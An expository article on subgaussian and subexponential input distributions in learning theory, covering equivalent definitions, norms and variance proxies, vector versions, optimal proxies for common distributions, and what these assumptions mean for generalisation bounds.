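# Subgaussian and subexponential input distributions in learning theory: what each tail assumption buys

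## What subgaussian and subexponential tails mean

A random variable is subgaussian if its large values are at least as rare, up to constants, as those of some Gaussian variable. It is subexponential if its large values are at least as rare, up to constants, as those of some exponential variable, whose tail probabilities fall off more slowly than a Gaussian's. Both conditions appear throughout learning theory as weaker substitutes for the assumption that all the data lie in some bounded region.

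### The learning problem

An input is a vector x of d real numbers. Its label y, the quantity to predict, is either a real number (regression) or +1 or −1 (classification). Pairs (x, y) follow an unknown probability distribution D. A learning algorithm receives a sample of n pairs drawn independently from D and outputs a predictor h. A loss function scores each prediction, for example by the squared error (h(x) − y)², or by 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

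The aim is for h to have a small expected loss on a fresh pair from D. Nobody can compute this loss, because D is unknown, but the algorithm can compute the average loss of h on the sample. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Any sample may be unrepresentative of D, so a theorem about the gap has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap is at most ε", where ε depends on n, d and the confidence parameter δ.

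Many theorems about classification also compare the error of h with opt, the smallest error rate that any classifier in a given class achieves on D. In the standard version of the problem, the learner must reach error at most opt + ε with probability 1 − δ. This is called agnostic learning when opt need not be zero. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) note in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* that, without assumptions on the inputs or the labels, the task is computationally hard for even the simplest classes, such as halfspaces, which label a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. One common remedy is to assume something about the distribution of x alone, so a tail condition can affect an algorithm's running time as well as the number of examples it needs.

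### Why an unbounded input is a threat

If every loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of n examples moves the sample average by at most 1/n. The bounded difference inequality, a standard tool, turns such limits into a guarantee. Maurer and Pontil (2021) point out in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities* that the tool is useless when a single example can have unlimited influence, as it can with squared error and unbounded inputs.

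Whatever tool is used to prove it, a bound on the gap between the sample average and the expected loss needs some assumption on the loss distribution. Suppose the loss of a fixed predictor equals a large number M with probability 1/(10n) and is 0 otherwise. A sample of n examples contains no loss of M with probability at least 9/10. In that case the sample average is 0, while the expected loss is M/(10n). Since M can be arbitrarily large, no finite bound on the gap can hold for all such distributions with failure probability below 9/10.

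Now suppose the loss also satisfies a tail condition, so that it exceeds t with probability at most 2 exp(−t/K) for some fixed scale K. Setting t just below M gives 1/(10n) ≤ 2 exp(−M/K), which rearranges to M ≤ K log(20n), with log the natural logarithm. The gap in the bad event is now at most K log(20n)/(10n), or about K/1,000 for n = 1,000. As before, no single number caps the loss for all n, but the values that a sample is likely to miss are now too small to matter.

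### Four descriptions of a subgaussian variable

Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, the second edition of a widely used textbook, describes subgaussian variables in four ways. Write P for probability and E for expectation. A random variable X is subgaussian if, for some K > 0, it satisfies any one of these:

- Tail bound: P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²) for every t ≥ 0.
- Moment bound: (E|X|^p)^(1/p) ≤ K√p for every p ≥ 1.
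- Exponential-square bound: E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2.
- Generating-function bound, for X with mean zero: E exp(uX) ≤ exp(K²u²) for every real u.

The function u ↦ E exp(uX) is the moment generating function of X. The value of K may differ from line to line, but the smallest values that work differ by at most an absolute constant factor, one that does not depend on X. Any constant greater than 1 could replace the 2 in the tail bound.

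The proofs are short and worth following, because they show how to trade one kind of information about a variable for another. Start from the tail bound, and divide X by K so that the bound holds with K = 1. The expectation of a nonnegative variable is the integral of its tail probabilities. For |X|^p, after a change of variable, this reads

E|X|^p = ∫₀^∞ P(|X| ≥ t) p t^(p−1) dt ≤ ∫₀^∞ 2 exp(−t²) p t^(p−1) dt = p Γ(p/2),

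where Γ is the gamma function, the continuous version of the factorial. Since Γ(z) ≤ 3z^z for z ≥ 1/2, the right side is at most 3p(p/2)^(p/2). Its p-th root is at most 3√p, which is the moment bound.

Next take the moment bound, again with K = 1, and expand the exponential as a power series:

E exp(λ²X²) = 1 + Σ λ^(2p) E[X^(2p)] / p!, summed over p = 1, 2, 3, …

The moment bound gives E[X^(2p)] ≤ (2p)^p, and p! ≥ (p/e)^p, so each term in the expansion of E[exp(λ²X²)] is at most (2eλ²)^p. These bounds form a geometric series. With λ = 1/(2√e), its ratio is 1/2 and its sum is 2, which gives the exponential-square bound with K = 2√e ≈ 3.3.

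Conversely, the bound E exp(X²) ≤ 2 implies a tail bound. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable Y is at least a > 0 with probability at most E[Y]/a. Taking Y = exp(X²) and a = exp(t²) gives P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²) E exp(X²) ≤ 2 exp(−t²) for t ≥ 0.

The generating-function bound leads to a tail bound by a related argument, the exponential moment method. For any u > 0,

P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−ut) E exp(uX) ≤ exp(−ut + K²u²).

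The right side is smallest at u = t/(2K²), where it equals exp(−t²/(4K²)). The same argument for −X bounds the other tail. This fourth description is the convenient one for sums because the moment generating function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their moment generating functions, so the values of K² add. Hoeffding's inequality for averages uses this. X must have mean zero because, for small u, E exp(uX) is close to 1 + u E[X], while exp(K²u²) has no term linear in u. A non-zero mean would therefore break the bound for one sign of u.

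### The subgaussian norm and the variance proxy

The subgaussian norm of X, usually written with the subscript ψ₂, is the smallest K > 0 for which E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2. It is a true norm, so the norm of X + Y is at most the sum of the norms of X and Y, even when X and Y are dependent. Subtracting the mean from X raises the norm by at most a constant factor.

The other common measure of scale is the variance proxy, a number s² with

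E exp(u(X − E[X])) ≤ exp(s²u²/2) for every u.

The factor 1/2 makes the smallest variance proxy of a Gaussian variable equal its variance σ², because the left side of the inequality is then exactly exp(σ²u²/2). For every other variable, the proxy is at least the variance, and it can be much larger when X is almost always near its mean and very rarely far away. Jean-Pierre Kahane introduced subgaussian variables in 1960, and the early papers used a similar notion, in which the variables had mean zero and a norm that corresponds to the smallest s.

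Authors often convert between the two measures, and for decades they used whatever constant their own proof gave. Leskelä and Zhukov (2025), in *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter*, found the sharp constants for centred variables. The smallest s lies between √(3/8) ≈ 0.61 and √(log 2) ≈ 0.83 times the subgaussian norm. The standard Gaussian attains the lower value, and a fair coin flip between −1 and +1 attains the upper. The upper constants they collected from earlier work range from 1.12 to 2.83. The difference matters because s enters most bounds as s², so converting with 2.83 instead of 0.83 inflates the variance proxy more than elevenfold.

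### Subexponential variables

The subexponential condition is weaker and replaces squares with first powers. A variable X is subexponential if P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K) for every t ≥ 0. Equivalently, up to constants in K, its moments satisfy (E|X|^p)^(1/p) ≤ Kp, or E exp(|X|/K) ≤ 2. The smallest K in the last condition is the subexponential norm, written ‖X‖_ψ₁. The proofs of equivalence are almost the same as in the subgaussian case. For example, when K = 1, integrating the tail gives E|X|^p ≤ 2pΓ(p) ≤ 2p^p, and the p-th root is at most 2p.

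The moment generating function of a centred subexponential variable satisfies a bound of the same form as in the subgaussian case, E exp(uX) ≤ exp(K²u²), but only for |u| ≤ 1/K. The two cases agree near u = 0 because any centred variable with variance one and a generating function finite near zero satisfies E exp(uX) ≈ 1 + u²/2 there, whatever its tail. Further out, the expectation may be infinite, as it is for an exponential variable with mean one when u ≥ 1. *Sub-Gaussian and subexponential fluctuation-response inequalities* (2020) gives an example more relevant to learning theory. If Z is a standard Gaussian, then Z² − 1 has moment generating function exp(−u)/√(1 − 2u), which exists only for u < 1/2.

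The cap on u explains the shape of the tail. In the exponential moment method with K = 1, the best choice of u was t/2. A subexponential variable permits that choice up to t = 2, so its bound there is the same as for a subgaussian variable. For larger t, the best allowed choice is u = 1, and the bound becomes exp(1 − t), whose exponent is linear in t. This is why a subexponential variable looks subgaussian within a few multiples of its scale and differs only in the far tail. Bernstein's inequality for averages has the same two regimes.

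The weaker subexponential condition gives a larger bound on the largest of n draws. By a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, all n values of |X| are at most K√(log(2n/δ)) in the subgaussian case and at most K log(2n/δ) in the subexponential case. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, these bounds are 3.8K and 14.5K, and either is a workable substitute for a hard bound on the data. The two conditions differ much more in how they bound the probability that a single |X| exceeds 10K, which is at most 2 exp(−100) in the subgaussian case and at most 2 exp(−10), roughly one in eleven thousand, in the subexponential case.

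Vershynin places both classes in a chain of implications, none of which reverses. Bounded variables are subgaussian, subgaussian variables are subexponential, subexponential variables have finite moments of every order, and variables with finite moments of every order have finite variance.

### Strictly subexponential tails

Between the two conditions lies a continuous family. A variable is strictly subexponential if, for some g > 0 and some K,

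P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^(1+g)) for every t ≥ 0.

At g = 1 this is the subgaussian condition, and as g falls to 0 it approaches the subexponential condition without reaching it. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives the definition in this form and applies it to every direction of a random vector. Integrating the tail as before shows that (E|X|^p)^(1/p) grows at most like p^(1/(1+g)), which is √p at g = 1 and approaches p as g falls to 0.

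The moment generating function changes less smoothly between the two classes. For any g > 0, however small, it is finite for every u, as in the subgaussian class, because t^(1+g) eventually outgrows ut. Its logarithm grows at most like u^((1+g)/g) for large u, which is u² when g = 1 and u¹¹ when g = 0.1. At g = 0, the subexponential case, the function may be infinite for large u.

Tail decay matters in learning theory because a polynomial approximation can be very large outside the region where it is accurate. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) approximates a neural network by a polynomial that is accurate inside a ball of radius R and has degree roughly proportional to R. Outside the ball, the polynomial can reach a size of about exp(R), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A tail of order exp(−R^(1+g)) outweighs that growth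 for every positive g once R is large, but a tail of order exp(−R) does not necessarily do so. Running time increases as g shrinks, because its exponent contains a power of order 1/g.

Their definition bounds the tail by exp(−Ct^(1+g)), with no factor of 2 in front. Taken literally, this excludes a fair coin flip between −1 and +1, since |X| exceeds 1/2 with probability one and the bound at t = 1/2 is below one. The argument doesn't depend on this exclusion, and adding the factor of 2 fixes it.

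The same idea extends to tails heavier than exponential. *The Sample Complexity of Meta Sparse Regression* (2020) works with tails of order exp(−t^α) for any α > 0, where α = 2 is subgaussian and α = 1 is subexponential. The corresponding measure of scale is the smallest K with E exp((|X|/K)^α) ≤ 2. For α < 1 it is only a quasi-norm, because the triangle inequality holds with an extra constant factor.

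### Squares and products

A single proof often has to use both conditions because the square of a subgaussian variable is subexponential. If X has subgaussian norm K, then E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2, which is also the subexponential condition for X² with scale K². The subexponential norm of X² therefore equals the square of the subgaussian norm of X, and X is subgaussian if and only if X² is subexponential.

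Products behave in the same way. Let X and Y be subgaussian, not necessarily independent, and rescale both to norm 1. The inequality ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2, used twice, gives

E exp(|XY|) ≤ E[exp(X²/2) exp(Y²/2)] ≤ ½ E[exp(X²) + exp(Y²)] ≤ 2.

Undoing the scaling, the subexponential norm of XY is at most the product of the two subgaussian norms.

Learning theory often deals with squares and products of the data. The squared error of a linear predictor is the square of a linear function of the data, an entry of a sample covariance matrix is an average of products of two coordinates, and the squared length of an input is a sum of squares. Squares and products of subgaussian variables are subexponential, so proofs that assume subgaussian inputs often have to bound averages of subexponential quantities. Bernstein's inequality still applies, since it only needs exponential moments to be finite near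 zero.

The square of a subexponential variable need not be subexponential. If P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K), then P(X² ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−√t/K), which decays more slowly than any exponential. When X is exponential, the moment generating function of X² is infinite for every u > 0, so the exponential moment method cannot be applied. A product of three subgaussian variables can cause the same difficulty. The reciprocals of the tail exponents add, so three factors with α = 2 give a product with 1/α = 3/2, or α = 2/3. *The Sample Complexity of Meta Sparse Regression* contains sums of products with this exponent.

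### From numbers to vectors

Inputs are vectors in d dimensions, so the standard definitions apply the scalar conditions to one-dimensional projections. A random vector x is subgaussian if the inner product ⟨x, v⟩, which is a single random number, is subgaussian for every unit vector v. The subgaussian norm of x is the largest subgaussian norm of ⟨x, v⟩ over all unit vectors v. The subexponential and strictly subexponential versions are defined the same way.

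The definition covers every direction, not just the d coordinate axes, because a vector's norm can be much larger than the norms of its coordinates. For example, if Z is a standard Gaussian variable, every coordinate of the vector (Z, Z, …, Z) has the same norm as Z, but the projection onto the diagonal direction is √d · Z, whose norm is √d times larger. But if the coordinates are independent with mean zero, the norm of the vector is within a constant factor of the largest norm among its coordinates.

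Papers use the word "marginal" in two senses. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume a "sub-gaussian x-marginal", meaning the distribution of the whole input x with the labels ignored. *Moment-Matching Polynomials* (2013) calls a distribution subgaussian if "every marginal" has a light tail, where a marginal is a projection onto a line. Both usages are correct, since both kinds of marginal come from ignoring part of a joint distribution. Calling the distribution of x the "input marginal" and ⟨x, v⟩ a "projection" avoids the ambiguity.

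Confusing the size of the projections with the length of the vector is a more serious mistake. Call x isotropic if it has mean zero and variance one in every direction. (Vershynin requires only that E⟨x, v⟩² = 1 for every unit v, which leaves the mean free.) The squared length of x is the sum of its d squared coordinates, each with expectation one, so its expectation is d. A typical length is thus of order √d, while a typical projection is of order 1. In 10,000 dimensions, x has length about 100, but its component in any direction fixed beforehand is usually at most 2 or 3 in absolute value if x is Gaussian.

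The length of x is consistent with the definition of a subgaussian vector, because the definition concerns directions chosen before x is drawn. The length is the projection of x onto its own direction, which changes with every draw.

If the coordinates are independent and subgaussian, the length differs from √d by a subgaussian amount whose norm does not grow with d. This is because the squared length fluctuates around d by about √d, and the square root of d ± √d is within a constant of √d. The result can fail without independence. For example, let x be √2 times a standard Gaussian vector with probability one half and the zero vector otherwise. This x is isotropic and has a subgaussian norm that does not depend on d, but its length is either 0 or close to √(2d).

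Controlling the length of x doesn't control its projections either. Suppose x lies at distance √d from the origin along one of the d coordinate axes, with the axis and sign chosen uniformly at random. Then x is isotropic and its length is always exactly √d. But its projection onto the first axis equals ±√d with probability 1/d, so the exponential-square condition forces K² to be at least d/log(d + 1), and the subgaussian norm K grows almost as fast as √d. The vector is still subgaussian, as every bounded vector is, but a theorem whose error scales with K would give only a weak guarantee.

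A reader therefore needs to check which quantity a theorem constrains. Several of the bounds in Maurer and Pontil contain the subexponential norm of the length of x. For isotropic inputs this norm is at least of order √d, so these bounds depend on the dimension even where d does not appear explicitly. Maurer and Pontil concede that the condition "may seem quite restrictive" and that the general way of estimating the norm from the coordinates depends poorly on d. They argue that in many applications x is a bounded signal plus small unbounded noise, in which case the norm of the length is small for reasons unrelated to d.

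### One word with two meanings, and norms with several scales

In the probability literature on extreme events, "subexponential" means nearly the reverse of what it means above. There it describes nonnegative variables for which, with X₁ and X₂ independent copies,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) gives an equivalent form in which, given that the sum exceeds a threshold, the probability that X₁ alone exceeds it tends to one half as the threshold grows. A large total therefore almost always comes from one large term, and the two variables are equally likely to supply it. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) calls this the principle of one large jump and credits Čistjakov with showing in 1964 that all such distributions are heavy-tailed.

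Heavy-tailed has a precise sense here. *Tube formula for spherically contoured random fields with subexponential marginals* (2025) defines it as E exp(uX) = ∞ for every u > 0. A nonnegative variable that is subexponential in the learning theorist's sense has E exp(X/K) ≤ 2 for some K. The two classes therefore have no member in common. The exponential distribution, the model case of the light-tailed class, fails the heavy-tail test outright: for two independent exponential variables with mean one the ratio above equals 1 + x, which tends to infinity instead of 2. The prefix refers to different things. In learning theory the tail lies below an exponential curve, and in the study of extremes the rate of decay lies below an exponential rate. The title of the 2025 paper has "subexponential" in the heavy-tailed sense, so a search for the light-tailed condition will turn it up. (Computer scientists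 also speak of subexponential running time, which has nothing to do with tails.)

Authors who agree on which variables are subgaussian may still define the subgaussian norm differently. Maurer and Pontil define it by moment growth, as the largest value of (E|X|^p)^(1/p)/√p over p > 1, and define the subexponential norm the same way with p in place of √p. Under their definitions, the subexponential norm of X² is at most twice the squared subgaussian norm of X, whereas under Vershynin's the two are equal. Others report the square root of the smallest variance proxy. For a standard Gaussian variable, the three conventions give about 0.80 (moments), 1.63 (exponential square) and 1 (variance proxy). A sample size proportional to K² can therefore change by a factor of about four if the reader takes K from one paper and the formula from another.

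## Which common distributions satisfy each condition

For most textbook distributions, a one-line calculation with the tail or the moment generating function shows which conditions hold. In the table, Z is a standard Gaussian, and "subexponential only" means subexponential but not subgaussian.

| Distribution | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance σ² | subgaussian | E exp(uX) = exp(σ²u²/2) |
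| Rademacher (−1 or +1, equally likely) | subgaussian | E exp(uX) = cosh u ≤ exp(u²/2), comparing power series term by term |
| Bernoulli (1 with probability p, otherwise 0) | subgaussian | never exceeds 1 |
| Any variable between −M and M | subgaussian | E exp(X²/K²) ≤ 2 at K = M/√(log 2) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | subexponential only | P(X ≥ t) = exp(−t) |
| Laplace (an exponential variable with a random sign) | subexponential only | its absolute value is exponential |
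| Chi-squared, k degrees of freedom | subexponential only | a sum of k squared standard Gaussians; E exp(uX) is infinite for u ≥ 1/2 |
| Gamma, scale θ | subexponential only | E exp(uX) is finite for u < 1/θ and infinite from there on |
| Poisson, mean m | subexponential only | E exp(uX) = exp(m(e^u − 1)), finite for every u but eventually larger than any exp(K²u²) |
| Geometric, success probability p | subexponential only | P(X > k) = (1 − p)^k |
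| Log-normal, X = exp(Z) | neither | (E X^p)^(1/p) = exp(p/2), which outgrows every multiple of p |
| Student t, ν degrees of freedom | neither | tail of order t^(−ν), so moments of order ν and above are infinite |
| Pareto, index a | neither | P(X ≥ t) = t^(−a) for t ≥ 1 |
| Cauchy | neither | tail of order 1/t, so not even the mean exists |

The log-normal distribution has finite moments of every order but is neither subgaussian nor subexponential. The Poisson distribution is subexponential, since its tail falls roughly like exp(−t log t), faster than any exponential. But t^(1+g) outgrows t log t for every g > 0, and the case g = 1 shows that a Poisson variable isn't subgaussian, even though its moment generating function is finite everywhere.

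In practice, knowing that a distribution is subgaussian or subexponential is of little use without knowing the size of K, especially relative to the standard deviation. Every bounded variable is subgaussian, including a Pareto variable cut off at one million and any variable limited to the finite range of numbers a computer can store.

### The constant for a rare event

A Bernoulli variable with p = 0.01, such as the indicator that a classifier errs on a random input, has variance p(1 − p) = 0.0099. A variance proxy usually comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which gives w²/4 for any variable in an interval of width w. Here w = 1, so the proxy is 0.25, about 25 times the variance.

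Hoeffding's lemma can be loose because its proof bounds a variance by its largest possible value at every u. The second derivative of log E exp(uX) in u is the variance of X after the probability of each value x is multiplied by exp(ux) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The reweighted variable stays in the same interval, and a variable in an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4, so integrating twice gives the lemma. For a Bernoulli variable with p = 0.01, the lemma uses a variance of 0.25 for every u, but the reweighted variance is 0.0099 at u = 0, reaches 0.25 only at u = log 99 ≈ 4.6, where both outcomes have equal probability, and then falls.

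The best possible proxy is the largest value, over all u ≠ 0, of 2 log E exp(u(X − p))/u². This quantity is a weighted average of the reweighted variance between 0 and u. Its maximum is

(1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p)),

or about 0.107 for p = 0.01. Half of this claim is easy to verify. At u = 2 log((1 − p)/p),

E exp(uX) = 1 − p + (1 − p)²/p = (1 − p)/p,

so log E exp(u(X − p)) = (1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by 2/u² gives exactly the formula, so no smaller proxy can work.

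Showing that no other u requires a larger value is harder. Kearns and Saul published the inequality in 1998. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2023), in *Strictly subgaussian probability distributions*, credit them with the constant but not with a rigorous proof. Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, refer readers to a detailed proof by Berend and Kontorovich from 2013. Marchal and Arbel also note that the same number is a valid proxy for every variable on [0, 1] with mean p, though not always the best one.

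The choice of variance proxy greatly affects the required sample size. Consider estimating the probability p = 0.01 of a rare event to within ε = 0.005, with failure probability δ = 0.05. A variance proxy s² gives n = 2s² log(2/δ)/ε², which is about 74,000 examples with Hoeffding's proxy and 31,000 with the best one. Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables, which takes the variance as a separate input, requires only about 3,400. Even the optimal proxy is a poor summary of a rare event, because it is almost eleven times the variance at p = 0.01 and the ratio grows like 1/(2p log(1/p)) as p falls to zero.

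### Optimal proxies for other distributions

A variable is strictly subgaussian if its optimal variance proxy equals its variance. This property is unrelated to strictly subexponential tails. Gaussian and Rademacher variables are strictly subgaussian. So is a uniform variable on [−1, 1], because it has the same distribution as an infinite sum of independent Rademacher variables scaled by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the variance proxies of independent variables add just as their variances do.

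Bobkov and colleagues list two necessary conditions, which come from comparing power series at u = 0. The third central moment must be zero, and the fourth must be at most three times the squared variance. The first condition rules out most skewed distributions, such as an exponential variable truncated to an interval. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for truncated Gaussian and exponential random variables* (Barreto, Marchal and Arbel, 2024) derives the optimal variance proxy for that distribution.

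For the Beta distribution on [0, 1], whose density is proportional to x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1), Marchal and Arbel proved that the optimal proxy variance is at most 1/(4(α + β + 1)), as Elder had conjectured in 2016. The optimal proxy variance equals the variance exactly when α = β. The proof for this symmetric case only requires comparing power series term by term. In the asymmetric case, finding the optimal value requires solving an equation numerically. If α and β shrink to zero while the mean stays fixed, the distribution concentrates at 0 and 1, and the optimal proxy variance tends to that of the Bernoulli distribution with the same mean.

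Symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for strict subgaussianity. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, found an asymmetric three-point distribution that is strictly subgaussian and symmetric ones that are not. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, showed that a variable that equals −1 and +1 with probability p each and 0 otherwise is strictly subgaussian if and only if p ≥ 1/6. The fourth-moment condition gives the same threshold, since 2p ≤ 3(2p)² means p ≥ 1/6. They also proved that the uniform distribution on any number of equally spaced points is strictly subgaussian, and released a Python package that computes optimal proxies numerically where no formula exists.

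No complete description of the strictly subgaussian class is known. The most general sufficient conditions concern the complex zeros of the characteristic function, z ↦ E exp(izX). Newman showed in the 1970s that a mean-zero subgaussian variable is strictly subgaussian if all these zeros are real. For symmetric distributions, Bobkov and colleagues relaxed this to zeros within an angle of π/8 of the real axis. Their condition is also necessary when only one zero lies in the positive quadrant, but they describe the general problem as open and "highly non-trivial".

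A subexponential variable needs two numbers in place of one proxy. A centred variable is sub-gamma on the right if, for some v > 0 and c ≥ 0,

log E exp(uX) ≤ vu²/(2(1 − cu)) for 0 ≤ u < 1/c.

Here v acts like a variance proxy, and c sets the scale of the exponential part of the tail. The pair isn't unique, and raising v sometimes permits a smaller c. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Feasible Frontiers for Sub-Gamma Envelopes*, computed the whole trade-off for infinitely divisible distributions, a family that includes the Gamma and Poisson. For a centred exponential variable with variance one, the best pair is v = 1 and c = 1. No larger v allows a smaller c, because the moment generating function is infinite for u ≥ 1. This pair gives a bound of √(2x) + x, which the variable exceeds with probability at most exp(−x). Using the exact moment generating function lowers that bound at every x > 0, by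 up to 13%.

If the distribution is unknown, the optimal proxy can be estimated from a sample, but Liu, Xu and Xing (2026) proved in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter* that this can be very slow. Even among variables confined to [−1, 1], the worst-case error of the best estimator shrinks only like 1/√(log n), a quantity that falls by a factor of about 1.4 when n grows from a thousand to a million. The rate is this slow because the proxy can depend on values so rare that the sample contains none. For any one bounded distribution, the error eventually falls at the usual rate of 1/√n, but no single sample size is large enough to guarantee this for all bounded distributions.

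### Vectors with a constant free of dimension

For a random vector x, the same questions apply to the projection ⟨x, v⟩ onto every unit vector v. Independent coordinates are the simplest case. If each coordinate xᵢ has mean zero and variance proxy s², then

E exp(u⟨x, v⟩) = ∏ E exp(u vᵢ xᵢ) ≤ exp(s²u² Σ vᵢ²/2) = exp(s²u²/2).

So s² is a valid variance proxy in every direction, whatever the dimension. The argument also works for independent subexponential coordinates, because |vᵢ| ≤ 1 keeps each product uvᵢ in the range where the bound on the moment generating function holds.

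The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius √d has dependent coordinates, since their squares add up to d. It is isotropic, and its subgaussian constant matches the Gaussian one. On the unit sphere, the first coordinate t has density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). The substitution s = (1 + t)/2 turns this into a Beta density with α = β = (d − 1)/2. Marchal and Arbel showed that symmetric Beta variables are strictly subgaussian, and rescaling preserves that property. Every projection of x therefore has optimal variance proxy exactly 1, for every d ≥ 2.

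If x is drawn from a mixture of mean-zero distributions, each with proxy at most s² in every direction, then s² is also a valid proxy for the mixture, because the moment generating function of each projection is an average of functions bounded by exp(s²u²/2). This proxy may be well above the mixture's variance. An equal mixture of mean-zero Gaussians with variances 1 and 2 has variance 1.5, but its optimal proxy is 2, because the wider component dominates the far tail. A mixture of infinitely many components with unbounded scale may not be subgaussian. For example, a Gaussian variable with an exponentially distributed variance has a Laplace distribution, and other random variances produce the Student t.

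A mixture of tight clusters that lie far apart has a large subgaussian norm, even if each cluster is Gaussian. Suppose x belongs to one of k equally likely clusters, and one cluster is symmetric about a centre at distance R from the origin. The projection of x onto the direction of that centre is at least R with probability at least 1/(2k), so the tail bound implies K ≥ R/√(log(4k)).

Log-concave distributions are the main class of distributions for which the subexponential condition is natural. Their densities have concave logarithms. Examples include Gaussian distributions, products of Laplace distributions, and uniform distributions on convex sets. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) give a short proof in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* that every isotropic log-concave vector is subexponential with a constant that does not depend on the dimension d.

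Fix a unit vector v and rotate the coordinates so that v becomes the first axis. Then ⟨x, v⟩ is the first coordinate of a log-concave isotropic vector. By a known theorem, it is itself log-concave, with mean zero and variance one. A moment inequality of Lovász and Vempala for one-dimensional log-concave variables now gives, for p ≥ 1,

(E|⟨x, v⟩|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 2p E|⟨x, v⟩| ≤ 2p (E⟨x, v⟩²)^(1/2) = 2p.

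This is the moment form of the subexponential condition. It implies a subexponential norm of at most 4e ≈ 10.9 in any dimension, by the same power-series argument as for subgaussian variables.

The subgaussian norm of an isotropic vector can grow with dimension even when the vector is bounded and its subexponential norm does not grow. Let x be uniform on the set where |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ r, with r² = (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, which makes x isotropic. The first coordinate satisfies P(|x₁| ≥ t) = (1 − t/r)^d for 0 ≤ t ≤ r, which is close to exp(−√2 t) when d is large. At t = r/2 this probability is 2^(−d). If x has subgaussian norm K, the probability is at most 2 exp(−t²/K²), so K² ≥ (d + 2)/(8 log 2). The subgaussian norm therefore grows at least in proportion to √d, while the subexponential norm stays below 10.9.

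### Scaled coordinate directions and one-hot words

For some isotropic bounded vectors, neither condition holds with a constant free of dimension. The earlier example was a vector x equal to √d times a coordinate direction, with the axis and the sign chosen uniformly at random. Its norm has an exact formula. For a unit vector v,

E exp(⟨x, v⟩²/K²) = (1/d) Σ exp(d vᵢ²/K²).

The sum is a convex function of the numbers vᵢ², which are nonnegative and add up to 1, so it is largest when one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. The worst directions are therefore the axes, and the earlier lower bound, which came from the first axis, is the exact norm:

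K = √(d/log(d + 1)).

For d = 10,000, the subgaussian norm K is about 33, compared with 1.63 for a standard Gaussian vector, so a sample size proportional to K² would be about 400 times larger. Switching to the subexponential condition doesn't remove the dependence on dimension, because the subexponential norm is at least √d/log(d + 1), or 10.9 for this d.

The large norms occur only in directions that put unusual weight on a few coordinates. Along the diagonal, where every vᵢ equals 1/√d, the projection is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If v is a random direction, the numbers √d·vᵢ look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. The projection is one of these numbers, chosen at random and given a random sign, so it is also close to Gaussian.

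The example is close to one-hot encoding, a standard way of feeding words to a learning algorithm. Each word in a vocabulary of size d is represented by a vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 elsewhere. The vector's projections lie between −1 and 1, so its subgaussian norm is at most 1.2 for every d. But if all words are equally likely, each coordinate has variance only about 1/d. Multiplying by √d brings the variances close to 1, as theorems for isotropic inputs require, but produces the counterexample without the random sign.

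The sign gives the vector mean zero, but the problem remains without it. Each coordinate would then be √d times a Bernoulli variable with p = 1/d. After centring, the Bernoulli formula gives an optimal variance proxy of d(1 − 2/d)/(2 log(d − 1)), or about 543 for d = 10,000. With the sign, each coordinate has the symmetric three-point distribution of Atouani and colleagues, scaled by √d and with p = 1/(2d). Its variance is 1, and its optimal proxy is about 505 for the same d.

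Word frequencies in real text are far from equal, which makes standardisation worse for rare words. The indicator of a word that appears with probability one in a million has an optimal variance proxy about 36,000 times its variance.

### Pixels, word counts and activations

We can often deduce which tail condition real inputs satisfy from the range of the data or the design of the network. But we can't learn how large the constant is for a particular dataset this way, because we haven't measured the tails.

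A pixel in an 8-bit image takes values from 0 to 255, so it is subgaussian with variance proxy at most 255²/4, or about 16,000. If a pixel is black in 99% of images and white in the rest, it is a scaled Bernoulli variable whose optimal proxy is almost eleven times its variance. In a whole image, a change in overall brightness moves all d pixels together, so the projection onto the diagonal can have a standard deviation of order √d even when each pixel has a standard deviation of order 1. Rescaling the data to make them isotropic removes that large variance, but it also magnifies directions in which the images hardly vary, where rare events can then produce large values.

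If a document consists of m independent draws from a vocabulary, the count of a given word is binomial. Its variance and optimal proxy are both m times the Bernoulli values, so their ratio does not depend on m. By the central limit theorem, the centre of the distribution looks more Gaussian as m grows, but the optimal proxy must also cover the extreme case in which one rare word fills the document. If document lengths have no fixed limit, their tail matters too. Log-normal lengths, for example, would make the counts neither subgaussian nor subexponential.

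Whether a network activation satisfies either condition depends on what is random. Suppose the weights are fixed and the activation is an L-Lipschitz function of the input, so it changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. If the input is a standard Gaussian vector, the activation has a variance proxy of L² in any dimension, by a classical concentration theorem. This bound does not hold for every subgaussian input. The length of the input x is a 1-Lipschitz function of x, and its fluctuations can grow with the dimension d, as in the earlier example of a vector that is zero half the time.

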